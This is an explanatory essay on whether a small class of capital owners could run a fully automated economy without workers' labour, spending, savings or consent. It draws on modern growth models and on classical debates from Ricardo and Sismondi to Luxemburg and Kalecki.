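# Whether a small class could own and run an automated economy without everyone else

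## The question and the terms it needs

An automated economy is one in which machines do most or all of the work of producing goods and services. No country has one today. Production still draws on most of the population, who work for firms, buy what firms sell, put savings into banks and pension funds that lend the money on, and mostly go along with property laws. Progress in AI and robotics raises the question of whether a small class could own and run an automated economy without everyone else. A small class here means a tiny fraction of the population that holds most productive capital and the power to direct it.

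People who have thought about this tend to give one of two answers.

The interdependence view holds that owners cannot manage alone and will have to share, because an economy without paid workers loses its customers, then its small savers, and eventually its legitimacy. Robert Reich's *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026) makes the argument about customers. Reich, a former US labour secretary, reasons that AI companies are worth little without demand for their products, that people need income to buy those products, and that AI is about to take away the wages that give most people their income. He had already argued in 2015, in The Christian Science Monitor's *What happens when robots replace all of our jobs?*, that the twentieth-century economy worked because workers and consumers were the same people, so rising paychecks bought more Kodak cameras and making the cameras created more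 jobs. His remedies now include wealth taxes that pay for childcare and healthcare, a public fund that would hold half of all AI shares and pay every citizen a dividend, and a basic income financed by taxes on the largest corporations. He expects part of the political will for this to come from AI leaders themselves, once they realise how much they need a consuming public. Much depends on this prediction about what owners will see as their own interest.

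The self-sufficiency view holds that owners of machines that build machines can buy, invest and govern among themselves. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell describes a world in which labour no longer limits production. Machines can multiply without running short of people to operate them, roughly like self-replicating robot factories, and their owners' share of all income rises towards 100%. Buyers remain, but they want different things. The very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach and have no use for ordinary houses around Kansas City. Trammell also notes that a ruling elite with an obedient robotic military could put down a revolt without any popular support. Most of his essay argues for steep, internationally coordinated taxes on capital, and he thinks democratic control could survive, so he is not recommending the world he describes.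 In *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, a personal essay rather than research, Mao claims more bluntly that an economy does not, from first principles, need human consumption, but concedes that past booms driven by investment and government spending in the United States, the Soviet Union and China all ended.

Reich and Trammell could both be right, because they address different cases. Reich is worried about the next few years and cites a short-seller's forecast that AI could eliminate 15 percent of knowledge-work positions within three years. Trammell sets no date and asks what follows once machines can do all the work.

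### An economy of a hundred households

To make the dependences easier to see, suppose a country has 100 households, no government and no foreign trade. Ninety-five households live on wages, and the other five own all the firms. In a year the firms produce goods worth 100, pay 60 in wages and give the owners the remaining 40 as profit.

| | Income | Spends on consumption | Saves |
|---|---|---|---|
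| 95 worker households | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 5 owner households | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The firms have paid out 100 and must get 100 back, or they will have unsold goods and cut production. Households return 70 by shopping. They save the other 30, which comes back only if somebody borrows it or uses it to buy new machines and buildings, which economists call investment. Buying shares from another household is not investment in this sense, because it only transfers existing property. If firms invest exactly 30, all the money returns and next year can look like this one. This loop is called the circular flow of income.

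Capital is everything productive that people can own and build, including machines, buildings, computers and software. Trammell defines it more broadly as everything productive besides labour, which includes land. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, 60 percent in the table, and the rest is the capital share. Aggregate demand is total spending on output. In a real country it consists of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports, but in the table's economy it is 70 of consumption and 30 of investment.

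The ninety-five worker households supply four things.

Labour is the obvious example of an essential input. If workers stay at home, the machines stand idle and output is close to zero, however much money the owners have.

Workers also buy more than three quarters of consumer goods (54 of the 70 units), so most of the firms that make those goods exist to sell to them.

Workers' savings matter less here. Workers put up 6 of the 30 units that pay for new machines, and the owners could cover that by cutting their own spending from 16 to 10. In a real economy the gap may be larger. There is a threshold, which one can call automation breakaway, past which savings from capital income and the earnings of machines pay for all the investment that further automation needs.

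The last is consent, which has no column in the table. The table assumes that the five households own the firms and that the other ninety-five accept this, turn up for work, keep to their contracts and don't vote or riot for a different split. Each owner household receives about thirteen times as much as each worker household, and somebody has to believe in that arrangement or enforce it.

Broad participation is the name for these four taken together: the labour, purchases, savings or consent of most of the population.

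Suppose machines take over all the work and wages fall to zero. The owners then receive the whole 100. If they still spend 40 percent of their income, as in the table, they consume 40 and save 60. Output stays at 100 only if firms invest 60, twice what they did before. Most of the disagreement about customers is over whether they would. People who hold the interdependence view ask why firms would double their investment after losing most of their customers. The other side answers that firms can invest in machines that make more machines, yachts, or anything else the five households want, and that the owners could also consume more. The arithmetic doesn't settle this. It only shows how much spending is needed to keep output at 100. In either case, the other ninety-five households get nothing unless someone gives them a share.

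### What labour receives today

The 60 in the example is a round number, but a realistic one. In the United States, workers received 53.0 percent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest figure in a series that begins in 1947. It is preliminary, with a revision due on 8 December. It covers businesses that produce about 76 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) and excludes government, nonprofit institutions and farms. The labour share can fall while pay rises. Over the four quarters to that date, hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after consumer-price inflation while output per hour rose 2.1 percent, so workers earned somewhat more per hour but received a smaller share of output.

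In Europe, by contrast, employees' pay in 2024 was 47.9 percent of GDP across the European Union, 54.5 percent in Germany, 51.5 percent in France and 39.5 percent in Italy, according to Eurostat's *Annual national accounts* (2025). The EU figure was 1.3 percentage points higher than in 2004.

The figures of 53.0 percent for the United States and 47.9 percent for the EU do not show that American workers get the better deal, because GDP includes taxes on production and imports, which are neither wages nor profits. After subsidies, these taxes are 11.2 percent of the EU total, and without them the employees' share is about 54 percent. Eurostat also counts the earnings of the self-employed with profits, although some of that money is plainly payment for work. Statisticians who count it as labour income get much higher percentages. Statistics Netherlands' *Wages rose faster than company profits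 in 2025* gives a labour share of 70.6 percent for the Dutch market sector, down from 81.4 percent in 1995. The German institute IW (2026) divides employees' pay by national income, which is smaller than GDP, so its percentage is also higher. Ireland's share is only 28.5 percent mostly because multinational companies book profits there.

So the change over time within one series is more informative than the gap between two countries. Even the change has many possible causes, and none of these figures isolates the effect of AI. But they do show that around half of income or more still pays for human work in these large economies, which is far from the case Trammell describes.

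### Who can change the outcome

Owners who need customers won't necessarily look after them. In the example, suppose each of the five owner households has one firm, the firms are the same size, and each pays 12 in wages. One firm replaces all its staff with machines that cost almost nothing to run, which saves it 12. Its former workers, who used to spend nine tenths of their pay, now spend 10.8 less. Because they spread their shopping over all five firms, the firm that sacked them loses only about 2.2 in sales and ends up nearly 10 ahead. The other four firms lose sales too, and their owners can make the same calculation. All five owners may understand that they need a consuming public, as Reich hopes they will, and each may still do better by cutting wages first.

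A decisive actor is one whose choice alone would change the outcome if everyone else's choices stayed the same. No single worker household in the example is decisive, because demand falls by less than 0.6 out of 100 if one stops shopping. The ninety-five together are indispensable, but none of them has any leverage alone, which is why unions, parties and governments matter so much to the argument. An actor may also be decisive while contributing very little to output, such as a single supplier of a part that nobody else can make, or an official who can refuse a permit.

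"Own and run", as in the question, also covers more than one thing, and the debate tends to run four verbs together.

Owning a firm means having a claim on its profits and on what is left if it is sold. Financing it means putting up the money for new capital, which a lender can do without owning anything. Directing it means deciding what it builds, whom it hires and what it does with its machines. This power comes from control rights (votes, board seats or contracts), which people who own very little can hold. Being permitted means having the consent of everyone who could stop the firm from operating, including the state that issues the licence, the court that upholds the contract and the neighbours who could block the road.

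The worker households in the example finance a fifth of all new machines through their bank deposits, but a deposit gives them no vote on which machines those are. Reich's public fund, with half of all AI shares, would make every citizen an owner in the sense of receiving a yearly dividend. Whether citizens would direct anything depends on who votes the fund's shares and how, which Reich doesn't discuss. A small class could therefore run an economy that it only partly owns. It could also own nearly everything but have to follow a government's orders.

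### Three stages of automation

How much any of these dependences matters turns on how far automation has gone, and it helps to fix three stages.

Partial automation means the present condition or anything like it, in which machines do many tasks, including some that people did until recently, but people still do a large part of the work. Capital and labour mostly make each other more productive under these conditions. In Trammell's illustration, a third hammer is less useful than the first two because a person has only two hands. As hammers accumulate, the return on each one falls and the wages of the people who can use them rise.

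Near-full automation means that machines do almost everything, but production still requires a few human tasks, such as a repair that robots can't manage or a kind of care that people will accept only from another person. Wages may have nearly vanished by this point, but Trammell points out that if labour is still the bottleneck for some important goods and services, demand for it could soar and the labour share could rise. In 2015, Reich expected roughly the same remaining jobs, personal attention and care, to pay very little. The difference probably lies in how many people can do the work. If all ninety-five worker households can do it and only a few are needed, they will compete the pay down. If only two can, they may be able to set their own pay, and either way they can stop production by themselves. The economy in that second case still depends on human labour, but no longer on *broad*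 participation in work.

Full automation means that machines can do every task in production, including building and repairing machines. AI and robots then become artificial labour, which does the work people do but which owners can buy and multiply like any other capital. Because the need for human workers no longer limits production, Trammell expects the owners' share of income to approach 100%.

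An argument that holds at one stage of automation can fail at another. A general strike is a serious threat under partial automation, but as full automation approaches, its force depends entirely on who does the last few tasks, and under full automation it has none. Once labour is no longer a bottleneck, it follows fairly directly from Trammell's assumptions that the owners will end up with all the income. This does not follow when machines can do 95 percent of tasks, because labour for the remaining 5 percent may be scarce. Reich's point about customers is strongest while firms build most of their capacity to sell to wage earners, and it weakens if production comes to serve the owners and the machines themselves. Saving out of wages shrinks as wages do, so at zero wages the owners must fund all their own investment or stop expanding.

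Consent fits this sequence less well than the others do. Policing and soldiering are jobs too, and a state might automate them before or after it automates factories. Trammell also distinguishes being necessary for production from being sufficient for destruction. People whom no employer needs could still have the power to destroy, for instance if AI makes it easier for small groups to do great damage, and owners might have to bargain with them.

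## Whether production can run without a broad workforce

In the country of a hundred households, output drops to almost nothing when the workers stay at home. With many more machines, the owners might avoid that drop, depending on how well machines can stand in for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. At an elasticity of zero, firms need machines and workers in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so extra machines are useless without extra workers. At higher values, firms can make do with more of one and less of the other.

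### Ten times the machines

Suppose the owners' capital grows tenfold while the workforce and the technology stay as they were. A standard way to write output is

Y = (0.4 × K^ρ + 0.6 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is capital, L is labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Both inputs start at 1, and the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 reproduce the 40 and 60 that owners and workers received in the example. If competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output, then

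capital share = 0.4 × K^ρ / (0.4 × K^ρ + 0.6 × L^ρ)

With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1. Multiplying capital by ten shrinks the first term from 0.4 to 0.04, and the capital share falls from 40 percent to 0.04/0.64, or about 6 percent. With σ at 2, ρ is 0.5, so the same increase in capital raises the first term to 1.26 and the capital share to 1.26/1.86, or about 68 percent. The table scales output to start at 100.

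| Elasticity | Output | Capital share | Owners' income | Workers' income | Output if every worker then left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 156 | 6% | 10 | 146 | 0 |
| 1 | 251 | 40% | 100 | 151 | 0 |
| 2 | 348 | 68% | 236 | 112 | 160 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 460 | 87% | 400 | 60 | 400 |

When the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, the owners have ten times as many machines but earn a quarter of their old income. Adding more machines wouldn't help them much, because output can't pass 167 without more workers. When the elasticity is 2, output has no such limit.

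The last column is the most relevant to whether a small class could manage alone. At an elasticity of one or less, no stock of machines produces anything without workers. At an elasticity of 2, the five owner households could lose all the other ninety-five and still produce 160, more than the whole country did at the start. The workers would have been earning 112 just before leaving, nearly twice their old pay, so high wages don't prove that owners depend on workers.

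### What economists have measured

Most of the evidence puts the elasticity below one. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found a long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87 for the American economy as a whole. They rejected a value of exactly one, the Cobb-Douglas case, which many textbook models use for convenience. In the example, ten times the capital would leave owners with about 4 percent of income at the low end of this range and 32 percent at the high end.

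Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2019), in *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but they put the figure at 0.3 after correcting for publication bias (journals print some results more readily than others), the use of economy-wide data, and studies that ignore how firms choose their capital.

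Thomas Piketty, the best-known dissenter, argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that capital has replaced labour easily for centuries, so the rich raise their share of income whenever they accumulate more capital. His evidence was that when capital fell relative to output in Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, the capital share fell too, whereas an elasticity of substitution below one should have raised it. Trammell thinks that heavy regulation of capital in those decades could explain the fall, as could counting housing as capital, since housing doesn't work alongside labour as a factory does. He also points out that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

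But these estimates all come from economies where somebody had to operate the hammers, looms and computers, so they are weak evidence about machines that need no operator. Trammell therefore thinks that Piketty will probably be right about the future, even though he was wrong about the past.

### Weak links

Production can still depend on people even when machines can easily replace them in any one task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the American economy on this idea, dividing production into many tasks. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks themselves are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 in the main version of the model. Each task is therefore a weak link, meaning that a shortage in one limits total output however much firms have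 of the others.

Their extreme cases give a sense of the size of this effect. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti suppose that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, accounts for about a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 20 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, raise it by 50 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and more than triple it if the elasticity is 0.75. The estimate therefore depends heavily on an elasticity that nobody knows very precisely.

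In the long run, the outcome depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If people must always do 5 percent of tasks, while machines do the other 95 percent in unlimited amounts, output ends up proportional to the number of workers, and capital's share of income falls to zero. If machines eventually do every task, the capital share rises to 100 percent. If human tasks keep dwindling but never vanish, the capital share settles at around 36 percent, close to where it is now.

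In the 5 percent case, owners who lost half the workforce would lose half their output, even though machines did nearly everything. Production would still need a broad workforce, concentrated in a few kinds of work. But Jones and Tonetti get this result by assuming that workers are interchangeable, so anyone a machine displaces can take up one of the remaining tasks. If those tasks required rare skills, production would depend on a few specialists instead, so the number of tasks left to people is a poor guide to how many people the owners need.

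It might also be hard to tell in advance which of these three futures is coming. When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at its historical pace, growth is nearly the same in all three for the next 75 years. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is best read as the point where the model no longer describes a real economy, but the timing in the model depends heavily on how fast machines improve.

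### When machines can do every task

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes instead that computers, with robots where necessary, can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. It divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand as the economy grows, or its price soars. Restrepo suggests food, energy, logistics and science as examples. Supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back growth, which may be true of hospitality, design and the arts.

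On these assumptions, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. If people kept one bottleneck to themselves, the machines' part of production would grow every year while the human part stood still, until it became worthwhile to move some computing power to the human part. A common objection is that comparative advantage always leaves people something to specialise in. Restrepo replies that when one trading partner is far bigger than the other, the bigger one makes both goods.

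Output then becomes a simple sum. If all work is bottleneck work,

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the machines' computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate everybody's work, and A converts computing power into output. Q keeps growing and H doesn't, so labour's share of income, H/(Q + H), shrinks towards zero. Once Q is 99 times H, a walkout by half the workforce costs half of 1 percent of output. In Restrepo's words, "we would not be missed".

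People would still earn something in this economy because their work saves computing power that has other uses. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He concedes that the proof fails if people also have to compete with machines for land or energy.

By his own figures, the world was nowhere near this point when he wrote. He cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21 operations a second, and puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so those computers could match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Both numbers are rough, and chip makers have added a great deal of computing capacity since 2023, but the gap to a workforce of billions is very large.

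Restrepo agrees with Jones and Tonetti that production contains bottlenecks, but they disagree about whether enough computing power could clear all of them. Care and therapy look like bottlenecks that might remain. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a tireless system that matched the best therapists in the world and knew the patient perfectly. Some people surely would, but it's enough for his argument that such work is supplementary, meaning that essential production, such as generating electricity, can continue without it. The rich may still pay very well for supplementary work, such as a human violinist's performance.

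Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, mention human oversight of AI among the services that might keep people in demand after full automation, along with childcare, sport and religion. If machines couldn't safely run an economy without human judgement about what they should do, oversight would be a true bottleneck. But it might need very few people, and the owners could perhaps do it themselves.

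Expensive robots would only delay automation. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, a machine that can do all human work exists from the start but costs too much to be worth building. As ordinary equipment accumulates, wages rise until the machine is cheaper than human labour. From then on, more capital no longer raises wages, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. This can happen without a sudden breakthrough in AI, as long as firms can build the machine at some cost and wages keep rising.

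Machines could also start building more machines before they can do every job. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines are built without workers, but consumer goods still require them, with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of exactly one. If capital grows by 20 percent a year and has a weight of 0.4 in the production of consumer goods, consumption grows by 8 percent a year and workers keep 60 percent of the income from making those goods. The owners could expand their factories without workers but would still need them to produce food and other consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on the elasticity being exactly one, and they are probably right not to rely on it much, but it does show that self-replicating machines alone would not make the owners self-sufficient.

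### From tasks to jobs

Most jobs combine several tasks, so jobs disappear more slowly than tasks do at first. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out the relation. Suppose a job has τ core tasks, all of which a machine must be able to do before it can take over the job. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and the tasks in a job are independent of each other, the probability that the job still needs a person is

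1 − β^τ

If machines can do 90 percent of tasks, and those tasks are spread randomly across jobs, a job with ten core tasks has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of including at least one that still needs a person. At 99 percent, the chance is about 10 percent. Employment therefore falls slowly at first and then steeply, with more than half of these jobs disappearing as the share of tasks machines can do rises from 90 to 99 percent.

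The 65 percent is probably too high for a real economy. Tasks in the same job tend to be similar, so a machine that learns one is likely to learn the others soon. If all ten tasks in a job always became automatable together, only 10 percent of jobs would need a person when machines could do 90 percent of tasks. Employers can also regroup the work. A hundred jobs with ten tasks each contain a thousand tasks, and people would still have to do a hundred of them. If tasks became automatable independently, those hundred would be spread across about 65 jobs, but ten full-time workers could do them all if the tasks take equal time and one person can learn several of them. Licensing rules, unions and habit might slow this reorganisation for years.

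The people in the remaining jobs needn't be badly paid. Edhan and Hellman find that, close to full automation, the loss of human tasks reduces total labour income and the number of human jobs at the same rate. Average income per remaining job therefore depends on other things, such as how much AI helps the remaining workers, and it can rise while total labour income disappears.

A growing stock of artificial labour does not always hurt human workers. In Edhan and Hellman's model, it raises total labour income as long as the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. If α is 40 percent, the threshold is 2.5. Human and artificial labour can therefore be fairly good substitutes, with an elasticity well above one, before adding more machines reduces human workers' income.

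### How much people still do

Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private businesses used machines for 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Capital's share of income rose much less, from 35 percent in 1950 to 42 percent in 2023, and was 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000. Each newly automated task moved income towards capital, but better machines offset much of this by making the old automated tasks so cheap that spending shifted back to what people did.

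These task shares deserve some suspicion because Jones and Tonetti obtained them by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when. They call this method heroic and label the whole paper preliminary. In their main version, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If automation actually went at half the speed ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

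If the 81 percent figure is roughly right, Edhan and Hellman's formula helps explain why mass employment has survived so much automation. At that level, about 88 percent of jobs with ten core tasks would still need a person. The two papers define tasks slightly differently, so the comparison is rough.

By AI companies' own accounts, machines are now taking over work fastest in AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication,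 reported that over half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

A rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months is very fast, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic could dismiss a quarter of its researchers, since the people who choose the questions and rescue stalled runs may be the ones who limit the pace. Jones (2026) makes the same point about mathematics in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

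A laboratory that had automated all its research would still need a building, a power supply and somebody to fix them. Jones and Tonetti count rewiring a renovated building among the tasks that people seem likely to do for at least several decades, along with running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Electricians may thus be harder to replace than programmers. Physical production may also matter more to owners than research. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically, whereas the effect of automating research alone is uncertain.

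### How fast machines could build machines

Growth figures suggest that capital cannot yet reproduce itself without people. Trammell reasons that in an economy of self-replicating factories, a better factory would copy itself faster, so each technical advance would permanently raise the growth rate. The most advanced economies have instead grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. The direction of innovation also suggests that firms are short of labour. If a firm has a hundred workers and a thousand robots that do the same job, making the robots 1 percent better is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better, yet most innovation still aims to save labour. The recent rise in capital's share of income could be the start of a change, but it could also have many other causes.

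Estimates of the possible speed therefore assume a condition that doesn't exist yet. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with a physicist about a possible "industrial explosion", presents one based on input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. It estimates that if labour cost nothing, industries could reproduce their own equipment fast enough that the economy would double in size roughly every year, even on conservative assumptions and under heavy regulation. At that pace, the tenfold growth of capital in the worked example would take a little over three years.

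Doubling every year is far beyond what today's economy could do. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with capital worth two and a half years of output, and 5 percent of that capital wears out each year. If an economy like that consumed nothing and invested all its output, its capital would grow by about 35 percent a year and take more than two years to double. To double every year, an automated economy would have to get more output from each unit of capital, for example by running its equipment around the clock or building more cheaply. Forethought's physicist expects a fast-growing economy to prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure, which would help.

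The estimate also assumes free labour, a point on which Restrepo disagrees with Jones and Tonetti. If only people could do one of the tasks in the chain from mine to finished robot, the speed at which they could do it would limit the doubling.

Land and raw materials set another limit. Trammell and Korinek don't expect it to constrain growth soon, because natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. In their model, when land earns 5 percent of income, full automation raises the capital share from 33 to 95 percent. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, long-run growth rises from about 1.5 percent to 20 percent a year, so output doubles in just under four years. That is slower than Forethought's estimate but still unlike anything in economic history. If some scarce resource had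 no substitute, however, growth would eventually stall, and nearly all income would go to whoever owned that resource.

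## How owners' spending could replace workers' spending

Somebody has to buy or use what machines make, however fast the machines multiply. In the example of the hundred households, workers bought more than three quarters of all consumer goods. Economists have argued for two centuries about what happens to an economy when it loses customers like these, and some concluded that the owners' spending could replace the workers' spending.

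### Ricardo's machine

The English economist David Ricardo at first believed that labour-saving machines benefited every class. He retracted this view in a chapter on machinery that he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He wrote that he had mistakenly assumed that a country's gross income grew whenever its net income did. Ricardo defined net income as profit and rent, while gross income also included the goods that supported the workers.

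His example is a capitalist who farms and manufactures necessities with a capital of £20,000. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, enough to replace the £13,000 and leave a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half his men to building a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine and goods worth £7,500 each. After he takes his usual £2,000 to live on, only £5,500 is left for the next year's wages.

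| | Before the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Goods produced in a year | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Capitalist's income | £2,000 | £2,000 |

In Ricardo's example, output halves and more than half the workers lose their jobs, but the capitalist is no poorer. Ricardo asks why the capitalist should care whether gross income is £3,000 or £15,000, provided that his net income of £2,000 is safe.

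Ricardo also considered what happens to a business whose customers disappear. A clothier trades cloth to farmers for food, which he gives his workers as wages. If a machine replaces most of these workers, he needs less food, so the farmers can't trade as much of it for his cloth. Those who still want cloth move some of their capital into making it, and producers stop making goods that nobody can pay for. The economy shrinks to fit the people who still have an income. This hurts the workers, but it doesn't ruin the owners, contrary to what Reich's argument suggests.

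The example needs some special assumptions. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reconstructed it with modern production theory and found that it works if, for instance, the machine suits only land that is better than the worst land in use. The capitalist introduces the machine because he expects extra profit, but competition for the better land soon turns the gain into higher rent for the landlords. If the landlords spend this rent on a luxury made by hand, the displaced workers can find jobs again. In Freni and Salvadori's numerical example, rents would have to rise from 1,100 to at least 9,350 for employment to recover fully.

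Ricardo didn't expect the harm to last. He thought that machines would be introduced gradually and that cheaper goods would let owners save more, giving them more capital to employ people. His follower J. R. McCulloch was more optimistic. According to *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019), he argued that lower prices would raise demand and that the extra production would re-employ the workers machines had displaced. Both arguments depend on new production needing workers. Ricardo took this for granted, writing that machines could not be built or operated without people, but it would no longer be true under full automation.

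### A king with a crank

The Swiss economist Sismondi had ridiculed this way of thinking two years before Ricardo's chapter on machinery appeared. He was answering an earlier passage, in which Ricardo said that a man who makes £2,000 a year doesn't mind whether he employs a hundred people or a thousand. Similarly, Ricardo thought it didn't matter whether a nation had ten or twelve million inhabitants if its rents and profits stayed the same.

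Sismondi replied that the only thing then left to wish for was a king living alone on the island, who would keep turning a crank and so "cause automatons to do all the work of England". This wording comes from the English edition of Marx's *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, where it appears beside the passage from Ricardo. Marx took both from a book by Eugène Buret. The editors' notes in the Progress Publishers edition trace the joke to the second volume of Sismondi's *Nouveaux principes d'économie politique* (1819).

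Sismondi meant this as an absurdity, but it describes full automation under a single owner quite well. The king needs no customers because the automatons produce for his own use. He has nothing to sell, so any surplus is just goods he doesn't want. A shortage of buyers can arise only when several owners produce for sale, as the five owner households do.

Sismondi raised another difficulty in 1820, in a dispute with McCulloch that the Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg retells in *The Accumulation of Capital*. If employers were a hundredth of the nation and had to consume everything the workers produced beyond what the workers themselves needed, after enough mechanisation each employer would have to consume enough to support 10,000 workers. Sismondi thought an employer might be able to consume that much in lace and ribbons, but not in wine and sugar. Luxemburg thought Sismondi had let McCulloch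 change the subject by assuming that owners spent their whole surplus on luxuries. She wanted to know who would buy the goods if owners used the surplus to expand production instead.

### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, argued in the 1890s that owners would buy one another's goods. He started from Marx's reproduction schemes, tables that divide an economy into industries making means of production (machines, fuel, raw materials) and industries making consumer goods, and show how much each must buy from the other. When a machine replaces a worker, he reasoned, demand for that worker's food and clothing disappears, but demand for machines, fuel and lubricating oil grows. Total demand can therefore rise while total consumption falls, as long as each industry expands in the right proportion to the others. He thought crises came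 from wrong proportions between industries, never from low consumption itself.

Tugan-Baranovsky took this argument to its limit in a passage that the Bolshevik theorist Bukharin (1925) quotes at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. In it, machines have replaced every worker except one, who runs them all and uses them to make new machines and consumer goods for the capitalists. If the capitalists would rather accumulate than consume, each year's coal and iron go into producing more coal and iron the next year, until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might sound like nonsense but insisted that it was true.

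Luxemburg replied that his proof was only Marx's table with different numbers, and that accumulation of this kind can continue indefinitely on paper. The table shows that the sums balance if owners place the right orders, but it doesn't explain why they would place any. She also called the independence of machine-making from consumption a mirage, and cited fellow Marxist Karl Kautsky's explanation of how it arises. Hundreds of firms may contribute to one shirt, including those that make the rails and steam engines that carry the cotton to port. In a country that specialises in steam engines, making them can seem unconnected to anyone's demand for shirts.

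Although Bukharin attacked Luxemburg in the same book, he agreed with her here and explained the connection in more detail. Factories build machines for particular uses, such as looms for making cloth. A boom in machine-making therefore leads to a surge in consumer goods, and if people can't afford them, demand collapses all the way back to the mines. Bukharin thought it would be pointless to produce coal and iron only to make more coal and iron. He added that producing the extra fuel would require more miners, who would buy consumer goods. This doesn't hold if machines do the mining.

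The jibe about the ceiling assumes that production is for consumption. It is much weaker if owners want growth, power or great projects for their own sake, since iron is useful to somebody who wants a fleet or the largest ironworks in the world. Bukharin's chain still has to end somewhere, but it need not end in a consumer good. He even conceded that the self-contained economy Tugan-Baranovsky imagined could not have a general glut, because too much iron would mean too little coal.

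His point about looms is harder to answer. Owners whose equipment makes goods for wage earners can't simply switch to making something else, because a loom is no use in a shipyard. A data centre is more adaptable, but a company that built one to sell software to offices still loses its revenue when the offices close, unless other owners want the computing power for something else. So even owners who could do without a mass market in the long run might lose a lot of money during the transition.

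Luxemburg's complaint about ink and paper is also still valid, and it is probably the more serious of the two. Tugan-Baranovsky showed that owners' orders could replace workers' purchases, but not that they would. Luxemburg went much further, arguing that a purely capitalist economy couldn't keep growing at all without outside buyers, such as peasants, less developed countries and governments. Few economists would defend that claim today, and the equation in the next few paragraphs shows why it doesn't follow.

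### Where profits come from

The Polish economist Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, used the same tables of Marx's to work out what determines profits. Suppose a country has no government and no foreign trade, firms don't pile up unsold stock, and workers spend all their wages. Everything that firms sell goes to workers, to owners or into new capital, and all the money that firms receive becomes either wages or profits:

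output = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment

output = wages + profits

Because workers' consumption equals wages, the two cancel out, which leaves

profits = owners' consumption + investment

Kalecki's own derivation divides firms into three groups, which make investment goods, luxuries for owners, and goods for workers. The third group sells some of its goods to its own employees, but this only recovers the wages it paid them. Its profit comes from selling to the employees of the other two groups, so it equals the wages those groups pay. Adding the other two groups' profits gives total profit, which equals the full value of the investment goods and luxuries, as before.

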